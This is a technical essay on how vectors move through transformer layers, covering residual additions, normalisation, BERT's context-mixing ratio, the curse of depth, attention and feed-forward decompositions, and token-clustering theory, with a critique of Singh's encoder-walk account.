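The left-hand formula applies if each addition is $r$ times the vector's starting length, and the right-hand formula applies if each is $r$ times its current length. After twelve additions with $r = 0.3$, the cosine with the starting vector is 0.69 under the first formula and 0.60 under the second.

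If all sublayer outputs have similar lengths, the left-hand formula roughly suits pre-norm models, where a longer running sum doesn't automatically make a sublayer's output longer. The right-hand formula is closer for post-norm models, where each output is added to a vector whose length stays about the same from layer to layer.

The difference is large in a deep model. The largest GPT-2 makes 96 additions at each position. With $r = 0.3$ throughout, the left-hand formula gives a cosine of 0.32 and the right-hand one gives 0.016. Random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.025, so 0.016 is indistinguishable from no relation, while 0.32 is far larger than chance would produce.

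Real additions need not be perpendicular to each other. If twelve additions, each 0.3 times as long as the starting vector, all point in the same direction at right angles to it, they add up to 3.6 times its length and leave a cosine of 0.27 with the start. If the additions cancel each other out, the cosine is 1. The formulas therefore give a baseline, and the cosine measured in a real model can be higher or lower.

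### Which parts of normalisation change the direction

Root-mean-square normalisation, the simpler version used in T5 and the Llama models, divides all of a vector's coordinates by the same positive number. Without a gain, this leaves the vector's direction unchanged.

Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes this as removing the vector's component along the uniform vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. If the original vector has cosine $c$ with the uniform vector, its cosine with the result is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For $c = 0.1$ this is 0.995, so subtracting the mean barely changes the vector's direction unless the vector has a large component along the uniform vector.

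Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven decoders, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B, and found that the hidden states have, on average, no component along the uniform vector. This was true even of the two Llama models, whose normalisation doesn't remove such a component.

The learned gain can turn the vector because it multiplies each coordinate by its own number. For example, a gain of $(2, 0.5)$ takes $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$, a turn of 31° (cosine 0.86). A learned offset can also turn the vector. Gupta and colleagues measured a sizeable angle between the hidden state and its normalised copy at every layer. Because the mean component is close to zero on average, most of that angle presumably comes from the gain and the offset.

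In a pre-norm model, normalisation turns only the copy of the vector that enters the sublayer. This rotation appears in a normalised trace but not in a raw one, so a normalised trace can show a turn when the state hasn't moved. Suppose the state stays at $(1, 1)$ through two layers with root-mean-square normalisation, and the layers have gains $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. The normalised trace goes from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 2)$, a turn of 62°.

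The normalised trace can also understate a real move. With a gain of $(1, 0.1)$ in both layers, a move from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, a turn of 45°, shrinks to about 6°. The normalised trace is still the better guide to what the sublayer receives, since very little of the second coordinate reaches it, but the raw trace better shows what the model carries forward.

### How much an attention block takes from other positions

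None of this determines how large $r$ is in a trained model. For attention in encoders, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) give the most careful answer in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture and a revised training procedure.

In these models an attention block outputs $\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{Attn}_i(X) + x_i)$. The attention part is already a sum over positions. Normalisation looks like an obstacle to splitting the output the same way, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on everything at once. But this standard deviation is a single number, common to all the terms, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. With $y$ for the whole sum before normalisation, a part $y_j$ of it becomes

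$$g_y(y_j) = \gamma\,\frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)}$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's coordinates and $s$ their standard deviation. Write $f^h$ for the map that head $h$ applies to a vector before weighting it (the value matrix, its bias and the head's slice of $W^O$). The block's output is then exactly $c_i + p_i + \beta$, with

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\Big), \qquad p_i = g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{ii}^h f^h(x_i)\Big) + g_y(x_i)$$

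Everything from other positions is in $c_i$. The position's own contribution $p_i$ has two routes, attention to itself and the residual connection. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

$$\text{context-mixing ratio} = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert p_i\rVert}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for 32 models: BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base with different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa. (They report five BERT sizes in the text but list six in the tables.) Their main data were 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. They also computed four cruder versions of the ratio to see what each component contributes.

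| What the ratio counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with an assumed equal share for the residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judging by attention weights alone, BERT-base appears to build each vector almost entirely (97.1%) from other positions. When everything in the block is included, other positions supply less than a fifth. The 48.6% figure comes from a common convention rather than a real measurement. The convention gives attention and the residual equal weight, which halves the 97.1% and means the result can never exceed 50%. The residual vector is much longer than this convention assumes.

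The ratio varied little across the 25 seeds, with a mean of 17.5% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On three other datasets, BERT-base stayed between 18.3% and 18.6%. The ratio varied more with model size, from 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, to 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24. A deep model can spread the mixing over many blocks.

Individual tokens vary widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Early layers mix more than late ones. Mask symbols, whose own vectors contain no information about the missing word, take in more context in the middle and upper layers (19–30%, against 15–20% overall). In BERT-base and BERT-large, frequent words such as "the" also take in more context than rare words, but this pattern disappears or reverses in the smaller models.

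Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention outputs are so short. First, the heads' maps shrink their inputs. Averaged over layers, the combined map multiplies the length of a random vector by about 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, though by 1.86 in BERT-tiny. Second, heads often give large weights to tokens whose mapped vectors are small, so a heavily weighted token may add very little to the output. The shrinking maps can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-base's map lengthens vectors by a factor of 1.30 and its mixing ratio is still lower than BERT-base's.

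The last drop in the table, from 22.3% to 18.8%, comes from the parts of normalisation that change a vector's direction, which are mean subtraction and the gain. Dividing by $s(y)$ does not affect the ratio because it scales $c_i$ and $p_i$ equally. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the drop to the gain, which is smaller on coordinates where attention contributes most.

A ratio of 18.8% means that the outside contribution is about 0.23 times as long as the position's own. If the two are at right angles in every block, the cosine between the vector and its start is 0.97 after one block and 0.73 after twelve. This conversion is rough, because the ratio measures only lengths and a position's attention to itself can also turn its own contribution. It still shows that BERT's attention mixes in little enough from other positions for a vector to stay recognisably close to its start. Kobayashi and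 colleagues note that their result fits earlier work in which classifiers recovered input tokens from BERT's hidden states.

But the ratio leaves out the layer's feed-forward network, whose additions may be larger, and the residual connection and normalisation that follow it. It also counts all of the incoming vector $x_i$ as the position's own, although above the first layer $x_i$ already contains information from other positions.

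In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) also included the second residual connection and the second normalisation. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks, combined the contributions across all layers and compared the resulting ranking of input tokens with one based on gradients. On movie-review sentiment, the rank correlation was 0.73 with the first residual connection alone, fell to −0.21 when they added the first normalisation, and rose to 0.77 with both normalisations. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The two gains in a layer seem to largely offset each other, so 18.8% probably overstates the effect of normalisation on the mixing by the end of the layer, and 22.3% may be the more useful figure. *GlobEnc* still leaves out the feed-forward output, because its non-linear activation function doesn't split into one term per position.

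### Why the running sum grows in pre-norm models

BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm encoders. In the pre-norm decoders that are now more common, the running sum usually gets longer with depth, so each later addition is smaller relative to it.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose $L$ sublayers contribute independent random vectors of length 1. The inner products between different vectors average to zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is $L$ and its typical length is $\sqrt{L}$. The next addition, also of length 1, has $r = 1/\sqrt{L}$, so it turns the sum by about 27° when $L = 4$ and about 6° when $L = 100$. To overwrite the sum, a sublayer would need an output about $\sqrt{L}$ long.

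A model can learn to produce longer output vectors in later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay discourages this, since longer outputs need larger weights. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that models avoid the penalty through the gain of each sublayer's input normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues found this growth in vector length in their decoders, most strongly in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the lengths also varied a great deal from token to token. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, tracked the growth during training in a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters. The variance of the layers' outputs stayed fairly steady in the lower layers, but in the upper layers it rose sharply after about 2,000 training steps and reached 175 in the last layer.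 That corresponds to a typical coordinate of about 13, compared with 1 in a normalised vector. Smaller initial weights didn't prevent the rise, so training produces much of the growth.

How fast the length grows is less clear. The abstract of *The Curse of Depth* states that the variance grows exponentially with depth, but the paper's lemma only places the growth between linear and exponential, assuming that vectors and weights are independent and normally distributed. The lemma's formula multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, which adds about $\sigma$ each time, so the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports that variance builds up from layer to layer, while the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks grow only moderately.

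### Sizes and angles in recent decoders

Csordás and colleagues measured both $r$ and $\varphi$ in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. They divided the length of each sublayer's output by the length of the running sum it joins. The sum grew quickly, as expected, but the ratio didn't decline smoothly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ would. It stayed roughly constant through the first half of the network, where the outputs grew about as fast as the sum. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

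The angle between each layer's addition and the existing vector changed at the same depth. The first layer's addition was nearly perpendicular to the vector. After a short stretch of mostly positive cosines, the rest of the first half had mostly negative ones, so those layers partly cancelled the existing vector. From the middle onwards the cosines were positive. An addition that points partly along the existing vector lengthens it more and turns it less than a perpendicular addition of the same size: with $r = 0.3$, the cosine between the vector before and after the addition is 0.975 at an angle of 60° and 0.958 at 90°. The upper layers therefore turn the vector less because their additions are relatively small and partly aligned with it.

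Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing features and a positive one as strengthening them. They caution that models may store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and that when a layer both writes a new feature and strengthens an old one, the cosine shows only the strengthening.

The pattern is fairly general. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that later layers also contribute relatively less in Qwen, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia models, and that the layers' additions are nearly perpendicular to the running sum in the middle of the stack, then become increasingly aligned with it. The main exception is Phi-1, where the trend in the angles appears to be reversed.

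These figures are the nearest equivalent to the context-mixing ratio for recent decoders, but they measure something different. Csordás and colleagues take the whole attention output, including what a position draws from itself, and compare it with the running sum. A true mixing ratio for a pre-norm decoder would separate the two sources:

$$c_i = \sum_{j<i}\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)), \qquad p_i = x_i + \sum_h \alpha_{ii}^h f^h(\mathrm{LN}(x_i))$$

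This is easier to compute than in BERT because no normalisation follows the sum. How far it falls below the relative size of attention depends on how strongly each position attends to itself, so the 18.8% can't be assumed to hold for Llama.

A small turn can still change the model's prediction. Csordás and colleagues reran prompts with one layer skipped and recorded what changed. Skipping a layer in the upper half had little effect on what the layers above it computed, and almost none on later tokens. But upper layers were about as important as lower ones for the prediction at the current token. The unembedding compares the final vector with many candidate tokens, and when two of them score almost equally, a turn of a few degrees is enough to change which one scores higher.

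### Does the growth make later layers less useful?

Sun and colleagues argue that upper layers change a token's vector very little, and call this the curse of depth. Using 256,000 tokens of web text, they measured the angle between states at different layers and divided it by 180° to give a distance from 0 to 1. In DeepSeek-7B the distance fell below 0.2 after layer 18, and in LLaMA2-13B it approached zero over the last third of the network. Removing single upper layers from such models barely changed their scores on a broad knowledge test. However, 0.2 is a loose threshold, because it allows a turn of up to 36°. Turning a vector that far with a perpendicular addition requires one 0.73 times as long as the vector.

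Comparing published models can't isolate the cause, so Sun and colleagues also trained two versions of the 130-million-parameter model that differed only in where the normalisation sits. In the pre-norm version, the upper layers were similar to each other and easy to remove, while in the post-norm version the lower layers were. The two formulas for repeated additions would suggest this pattern. Rescaling gradually shrinks the early contributions in a post-norm model. In a pre-norm model they keep their full length, and later contributions are added to a longer sum, so they change it proportionally less.

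Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. It held the variance in the last layer to about 25 instead of 175. At one billion parameters it lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 17.02 to 15.71. It is not obvious how the scaling helps, because at the start of training it makes the later additions even smaller relative to the sum. Any gain in their influence has to come from what the model learns afterwards. The perplexities are safer evidence than the distances the paper reports between neighbouring layers of the scaled model. Most of those distances are above 0.6, which by the paper's definition is a turn of more than 108°. A turn that large would take additions longer than the vector itself, so either the additions are that large or the plot uses another scale.

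Later work casts doubt on whether controlling the length is enough. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that adding layers to a model during training increased its use of the upper layers, even when it already had LayerNorm Scaling. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs with up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, and post-norm models failed to train at 192 or more. The paper's own design, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, kept improving. The ranking held after tuning each method's learning rate separately, although the result at 512 layers rests on a single run per method.

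## How attention and feed-forward layers move the vector

The residual connection limits how far one sublayer can turn a vector, but the direction of the turn depends on what the sublayer adds. Attention adds a mixture of vectors from the positions it covers, and the feed-forward layer adds a vector that it computes from one position alone. In both cases the model's learned weights strongly affect where the vector goes, so a plot of attention weights can be a poor guide to its movement.

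### Attention as a sum of heads

Singh's appendix derives the sum over heads in a few lines. Put the $n$ input vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $A_h$ be the table of attention weights of head $h$, with one row for each position. The head's output is $A_hXW_V^h$. Multiplying the joined outputs of all $H$ heads by $W^O$ pairs each head's columns with its own slice of rows:

$$\begin{bmatrix}A_1XW_V^1 & \cdots & A_HXW_V^H\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}W_O^1\\ \vdots\\ W_O^H\end{bmatrix} = \sum_h A_h X\,W_V^hW_O^h$$

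The two matrices at the end always occur together, so we can merge them into $W_{VO}^h = W_V^hW_O^h$. Each head therefore takes a weighted average of the input vectors and multiplies it by this fixed matrix to get a displacement.

$W_{VO}^h$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, but it first projects its input down to the width of a value vector. In the original transformer, it maps 512 numbers to 64 and then back to 512. Everything one head can add therefore lies in a 64-dimensional subspace, and the projection discards most directions of the head's input.

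The query and key matrices merge in the same way. With $W_{QK}^h = W_Q^h(W_K^h)^\top$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_iW_{QK}^hx_j^\top$, apart from scaling and any position bias. Since $W_{QK}^h$ is usually not symmetric, "bank" can attend strongly to "river" even when "river" barely attends to "bank". *Particle-Transformer LM*, an interactive page based on a 2026 paper by Mohammad Javad Latifi Jebelli, contrasts this with gravity and springs, where the force between two bodies is mutual.

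### The soft-cluster account

Singh describes each head as doing two things, clustering and aggregating. The attention weights define a soft cluster around position $i$, in which every other position is a member to some degree. The weighted average is the centre of that cluster, and the vector at position $i$ moves there. This move changes the vector's scores with the other positions, so the next layer gathers a different cluster. Singh summarises attention as a process that "gathers similar stuff from selected locations", where position biases select the locations.

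He also argues that training a model to predict the next token pushes a context's final vector towards the tokens that follow it, so tokens that often occur together should end up with similar vectors. Similarity would then indicate association, and a walk would be a series of moves towards associated material. Singh's similarity maps of T5-small loosely fit this argument, since numbers and brackets, which often occurred together in the prompt, have high similarity to one another.

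Similarity here means similarity after applying the learned matrix $W_{QK}^h$, which can give a token quite different neighbours. The three token vectors used earlier were river = (3, 0), bank = (1, 1) and money = (0, 2). With the identity as $W_{QK}$, "bank" scores 3 with "river" and 2 with "money". With a matrix that turns vectors by 90° anticlockwise, the query becomes (−1, 1), which scores −3 with "river" and 2 with "money", so "bank" now clusters with "money" instead of "river" even though the token vectors are the same.

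The residual connection adds the converted centre to the existing vector instead of moving the vector to the centre, so part of the starting direction usually remains.

### Three steps from "bank"

Suppose "bank" attends only to itself and to "river", through a single head and without normalisation. If its self-weight, the share of its attention on itself, is 0.4, the weighted average is 0.4 × (1, 1) + 0.6 × (3, 0) = (2.2, 0.4). If $W_{VO}$ is the identity, the residual connection adds this average to the original vector, giving (1, 1) + (2.2, 0.4) = (3.2, 1.4). Each of the other two rows of the table changes one thing.

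| Self-weight | Matrix $W_{VO}$ | Head's output | New state | Cosine with bank | Cosine with river | Cosine with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | identity | (2.2, 0.4) | (3.2, 1.4) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | identity | (2.8, 0.1) | (3.8, 1.1) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 90° turn anticlockwise | (−0.4, 2.2) | (0.6, 3.2) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

In the first row, "bank" gives most of its attention to "river", but its vector stays slightly closer to its own token than to "river". The vector crosses the halfway angle when the self-weight falls to about 0.36, so at 0.1 it is closer to "river". Picturing attention as a pull works well so far.

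This works partly because the vector for "river" is more than twice as long as the vector for "bank". If they had the same length, the new state would contain $1+s$ parts of "bank" and $1-s$ parts of "river" for a self-weight of $s$, so it would be closer to "bank" for any $s$ above zero. With the identity matrix, a single head therefore can't bring a position closer to another token's vector of equal length than to its own in one step. Several heads that add similar vectors can, and so can a matrix that lengthens or turns vectors.

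The third row gives the main reason not to read attention weights as a pull towards the attended token. Its weights are the same as in the first row, with 60% on "river", but the state ends up almost in line with "money", which received no attention. A matrix that reverses every vector would even push the state away from the attended tokens, giving (1, 1) − (2.2, 0.4) = (−1.2, 0.6), which has a cosine of −0.89 with "river".

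### Can the fixed matrices be set aside?

Singh lists four factors that steer an encoding walk: the features of the context, the association between them, the position biases and the matrices $W_{VO}$. He acknowledges that the matrices select what a head passes on, but argues that they are not part of the model's dynamic behaviour because they are fixed after training. In his view, the first three factors are enough to explain what the model does with a new text.

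That would be true if each matrix contributed a constant addition, since a constant cancels when two texts are compared. But the matrix multiplies. If two texts give averages $c$ and $c'$, the head's outputs differ by

$$cW_{VO} - c'W_{VO} = (c-c')\,W_{VO}$$

and the matrix is still there. In the example, lowering the self-weight from 0.4 to 0.1 changes the average by (0.6, −0.3). With the identity matrix the state changes by that amount, towards "river" and away from "money". With the 90° turn it changes by (0.3, 0.6), mostly in the direction of "money". What survives of Singh's claim is that a difference between two walks of the same token through the same model must originate in the text, which is true but says nothing about where either walk goes.

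Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give a formula that keeps both factors. They ask how much position $s$ contributes, through one head, to a feature in a later feed-forward layer. Let $f$ be the direction in the residual stream that activates the feature. Leaving normalisation aside, the contribution to position $t$ is

$$\alpha_{ts}\,\big(x_sW_{VO}\cdot f\big)$$

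A position with a large attention weight contributes nothing along $f$ if its converted vector is at right angles to $f$, and contributes negatively if that vector points the other way. Predicting a move therefore requires the attention weight, the position's vector and the matrix that converts it.

### How much a position attends to itself

The self-weight also depends on position. T5 adds a bias to each attention score according to distance, and Singh calls one head's set of these biases a position kernel. A negative bias at distance zero, or negative self-bias, reduces a position's attention to itself. He found that about 80% of the kernels in the encoders of T5-small and Flan-T5-XL (a larger T5 further trained on instructions) weaken this attention considerably. In the decoder, about 30% of self-attention heads amplify attention to distant positions.

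Adding a bias of $b$ to an attention score multiplies the exponentiated score by $e^b$. One encoder head in Flan-T5-XL has a self-bias of −0.66, which gives a factor of 0.52. If ten positions otherwise scored the same, this would lower the self-weight from 10% to 5.4%. A decoder head in the same model has a self-bias of +2.12, which would raise the self-weight to 48%. In Singh's plots of that head, though, the self-weight drops once the text is long enough for the head's equally strong preference for distant tokens to take effect.

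Singh thinks negative self-bias lets a vector move away from its own token. Without it, the vector would dominate its own cluster, because it probably has its highest inner product with itself, and the residual connection would then add the same vector again. As a result, a decoder would keep predicting the token it had just been given.

The figures don't support this very well. A vector is sure to score highest with itself only if all the vectors have equal length and $W_{QK}$ is the identity or close to it; "bank", for example, scores 2 with itself and 3 with "river". More seriously, the encoders have negative self-bias in four heads out of five, yet in Singh's plot the encoder's vector stays near its input token. Turning attention away from a position is evidently not enough to move its vector away from the input token. The low context-mixing ratio in BERT suggests the same. Singh also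 admits that he can't explain how vectors move away from the input token in GPT-style models without such biases.

The sample is also small. T5 uses the same biases in every layer, so the two encoders have only 8 and 32 kernels, and 80% of those 40 is about 32 kernels, all from one family of models. Singh says he has not surveyed other families exhaustively.

### What the feed-forward layer adds

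The feed-forward layer can also be written as a sum. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, has an input direction $k_m$ (a column of $W_1$) and an output vector $v_m$ (a row of $W_2$):

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_m c_m(x)\,v_m + b_2, \qquad c_m(x) = \max(0,\; x\cdot k_m + b_m)$$

*Failure by Interference* (2025) uses this split to trace errors in balancing parentheses. The output vectors are fixed, so the text can change only the coefficients $c_m$. Context affects these coefficients because attention has already added information from it to the vector at position $i$.

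The idea that these output vectors have readable meanings goes back to Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated a hidden state as a provisional distribution over the vocabulary and each neuron's output as a small change to it. Leaving the final normalisation aside, adding $c_mv_m$ to the state changes the score of token $w$ by

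$$c_m\,(v_m\cdot u_w)$$

where $u_w$ is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. Sorting the vocabulary by $v_m\cdot u_w$ shows which tokens the neuron promotes, and these often had a recognisable theme. Geva and colleagues used the finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost 50%, which is better evidence than the lists alone.

Comparing $v_m$ directly with the unembedding has the same weakness as the logit lens: it ignores what later layers do with the addition. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) also notes that later behaviour is hard to attribute to a single neuron because all the outputs are summed together.

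Another problem is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which are wider feed-forward layers that imitate the original with only a few units active at a time. They inspected 50 random units from a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-410M and 50 units from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a vector rather than imitate a layer. Without knowing which method each unit came from, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the autoencoder units. One transcoder unit in the first layer of GPT-2 small responded most to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mainly Polish.

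Each unit has one vector that determines when it becomes active and another that it adds. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups of neurons in the original layer, computing the input direction from $W_1$ and the output direction from $W_2$. A layer can therefore detect one direction and add a very different one.

Singh's word "filter" understates what the feed-forward layer does. He calls the layer a static feature selector and argues that its activation function is clearly a filter because it sets negative values to zero and lets the rest through. The layer is static, in that the same input always gives the same output. But the activation function zeroes negative neuron coefficients, not coordinates of the hidden state, and the layer outputs a sum of new vectors.

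A single neuron can show the difference. Suppose it has the input direction (1, −1), an offset of −2 and the output vector (−5, 5), and is applied to the first two states in the table above. For (3.2, 1.4), the inner product is 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2, so the neuron adds nothing. For (3.8, 1.1), the inner product is 2.7, so the coefficient is 0.7 and the neuron adds (−3.5, 3.5). The state becomes (0.3, 4.6), which has a cosine of 0.998 with "money". The two states were about 7° apart and are now about 63° apart, a change that selecting among the features of (3.8, 1.1) could not have produced.

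Singh's argument applies even less to the gated feed-forward layers in many recent models, including the Llama family. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) writes such a layer as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big[f(xW_{u1})\odot(xW_{u2})\big]\,W_d$$

where $f$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it.

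### Tokens as particles that cluster

A more mathematical line of work treats the vectors in a text as particles and depth as time. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) relates this approach to older models of flocking and of how opinions form in a group. The central finding is that attention makes the particles cluster. This resembles Singh's account, but the theorems also give the conditions under which it happens.

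Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, started from

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,V x_j$$

where $V$ has the role of $W_{VO}$. The model has one head, the same weights at every depth, and no feed-forward layer or normalisation. Without normalisation the vectors can grow without limit, so most of the results concern rescaled vectors. If $V$ is the identity, and under a condition on queries and keys, these converge to the boundary of a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), and for almost every starting arrangement to its corners. If $V$ has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, they gather on at most three parallel planes. If $V$ is minus the identity, the original vectors all shrink to zero. So the matrix that Singh sets aside decides which kind of cluster forms.

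Normalisation came in with *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues. Here every vector has length 1 and moves on the surface of a sphere:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_k}}$$

$P_i$ removes the part of the movement that would change the vector's length, and $\beta$ sets how sharply attention concentrates on the best match. With the query, key and value matrices all set to the identity, all vectors in three or more dimensions converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the value of $\beta$.

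If the dimension is at least as large as the number of tokens and the vectors start in random directions, the collapse occurs for any query and key matrices, as long as $V$ remains the identity. Which tokens attend to which can then affect how fast and where the vectors meet, but can't prevent them from meeting. Replacing $V$ with minus the identity makes the vectors repel each other instead of attracting.

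Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ show why the collapse can take a very long time. Each moves towards the other at speed $\alpha\sin\theta$, where $\alpha$ is its attention to the other, so

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -2\alpha\sin\theta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}$$

With $\beta = 9$, $\alpha$ is 0.37 at an angle of 20° but only 0.0001 at 90°, so vectors that start close together merge quickly while perpendicular ones hardly move. In simulations with many vectors, a few clusters formed early and lasted a long time before merging. This slow phase matters most for real transformers, which have tens of layers rather than unlimited time, but Geshkovski and colleagues had no proof of it for their general model.

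Their evidence from a trained model comes from ALBERT, a relative of BERT that does use the same weights in every layer. They tested only one random paragraph from Wikipedia. The inner products between its normalised hidden states moved towards 1 over 24 layers, and got closer still when the researchers ran the same layer 48 times. Inner products near 1 can also come from a component that all the states share, and we can't tell this apart from real clustering in the histogram without centring the states.

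Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) keeps $V$ as the identity and proves that the vectors still collapse to a point when each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. It also finds very long-lived clusters. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) lets the attention pattern change over time in a one-dimensional model, where all paths except at most one end at one of two values. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) stops positions from attending to themselves, which amounts to an extreme negative self-bias. Broad attention still drives the vectors together, but the model also has a large family of stable arrangements in separate clusters. Each cluster needs at least two members because a lone vector would have nothing nearby to attend to.

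Adding a feed-forward layer has a larger effect. According to *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026), a fixed feed-forward layer makes the resting states break up into separate points, and when attention pushes the vectors apart, they can't all end up at the same point. Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, train the layer instead. Their training objective scores only the final arrangement of the vectors and penalises large feed-forward weights. The objective is best met by leaving the vectors to attention through most of the depth and using the weights near the end, where attention has little time to undo the change. The vectors therefore cluster early, stay clustered through the middle layers and can separate again in the last ones.

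Isobe and colleagues proved this for very deep models whose vectors lean towards a cluster at the start. In simulations with 64 particles in two dimensions, the three phases appeared in all 20 runs at the standard setting, but strong noise weakened the clustering. Isobe and colleagues did not measure trained transformers and don't claim to explain them.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors spreads over, before and after each sublayer at the bottleneck of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% and the feed-forward layer lowered it by 6.6%, with the same signs for both models on all three datasets. This is close to the opposite of what the theory suggests, which is that attention draws vectors together and feed-forward layers can spread them out. The confidence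 intervals are wide (1.3% to 10.6% for attention), and the result covers only one part of the stack. Pythia also runs its two sublayers in parallel, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, so its feed-forward layer never receives the state after attention, which makes the Qwen result cleaner. Still, clustering in a model with one head and identity matrices is no evidence that attention draws vectors together at every depth of a trained model.

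## How far encoder vectors stay near their input token

Singh gives one example of an encoder vector that stays near its input token. The model is a T5-small fine-tuned to grade written answers, and the prompt contains a question, a scoring rubric, six graded answers and one ungraded answer. The input token at position 223 is "000". Singh's normalised trace for this position has eight points: the token vector, the input to each of the six layers, and the final output. He reports that the vector stays near "000" throughout.

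This trace covers one position in one small model, where the vector may be more likely than most to stay near its input token. "000" is part of "L:000", which Singh counts among the prompt's formatting markers, so the token probably occurs several times. If so, attention between the copies may mostly add more of the same vector. The trace also doesn't record the vector between the attention and feed-forward sublayers, so it would miss a vector that moved away and came back within a layer.

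Singh's broader evidence is a map of the inner products between all the encoder's output vectors for this prompt. It has the same bands and squares as the map for the token vectors, but is blurrier, and he attributes the resemblance to the encoder vectors generally staying near their inputs. However, if the encoder rotated all the vectors in the same way, their inner products would not change, even if no vector were still near its token. The map is therefore evidence for the weaker claim that the vectors keep their arrangement relative to each other.

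### Does training make an encoder return its input?

Singh expects the encoder's vectors to stay near their input tokens because "the target token is the input itself", but T5's encoder has no target tokens. In pre-training, Raffel and colleagues replaced stretches of text with placeholders, and the decoder had to write the missing text. In Singh's grading task, the decoder writes a label. Neither task penalises the encoder if the vector at "000" moves away from that token.

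Singh's reason fits BERT better, though less directly than it seems. BERT is trained to predict its own input token at only about 1.5% of positions, and at another 1.5% the input is a random token. But nothing in the text marks these positions, so what the model learns from them affects how it treats every visible token. At these positions, the visible token is correct half the time, and the best strategy is to predict that token unless the context suggests it was randomly replaced.

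Even this doesn't require the final vector to lie close to the token vector. In Google's released code, BERT passes the final vector through one more small layer before comparing it with the embedding matrix. The loss can therefore be low even when the final vector points in a quite different direction from the token vector, as long as the model can compute the token from it.

### Recovering the input token from BERT

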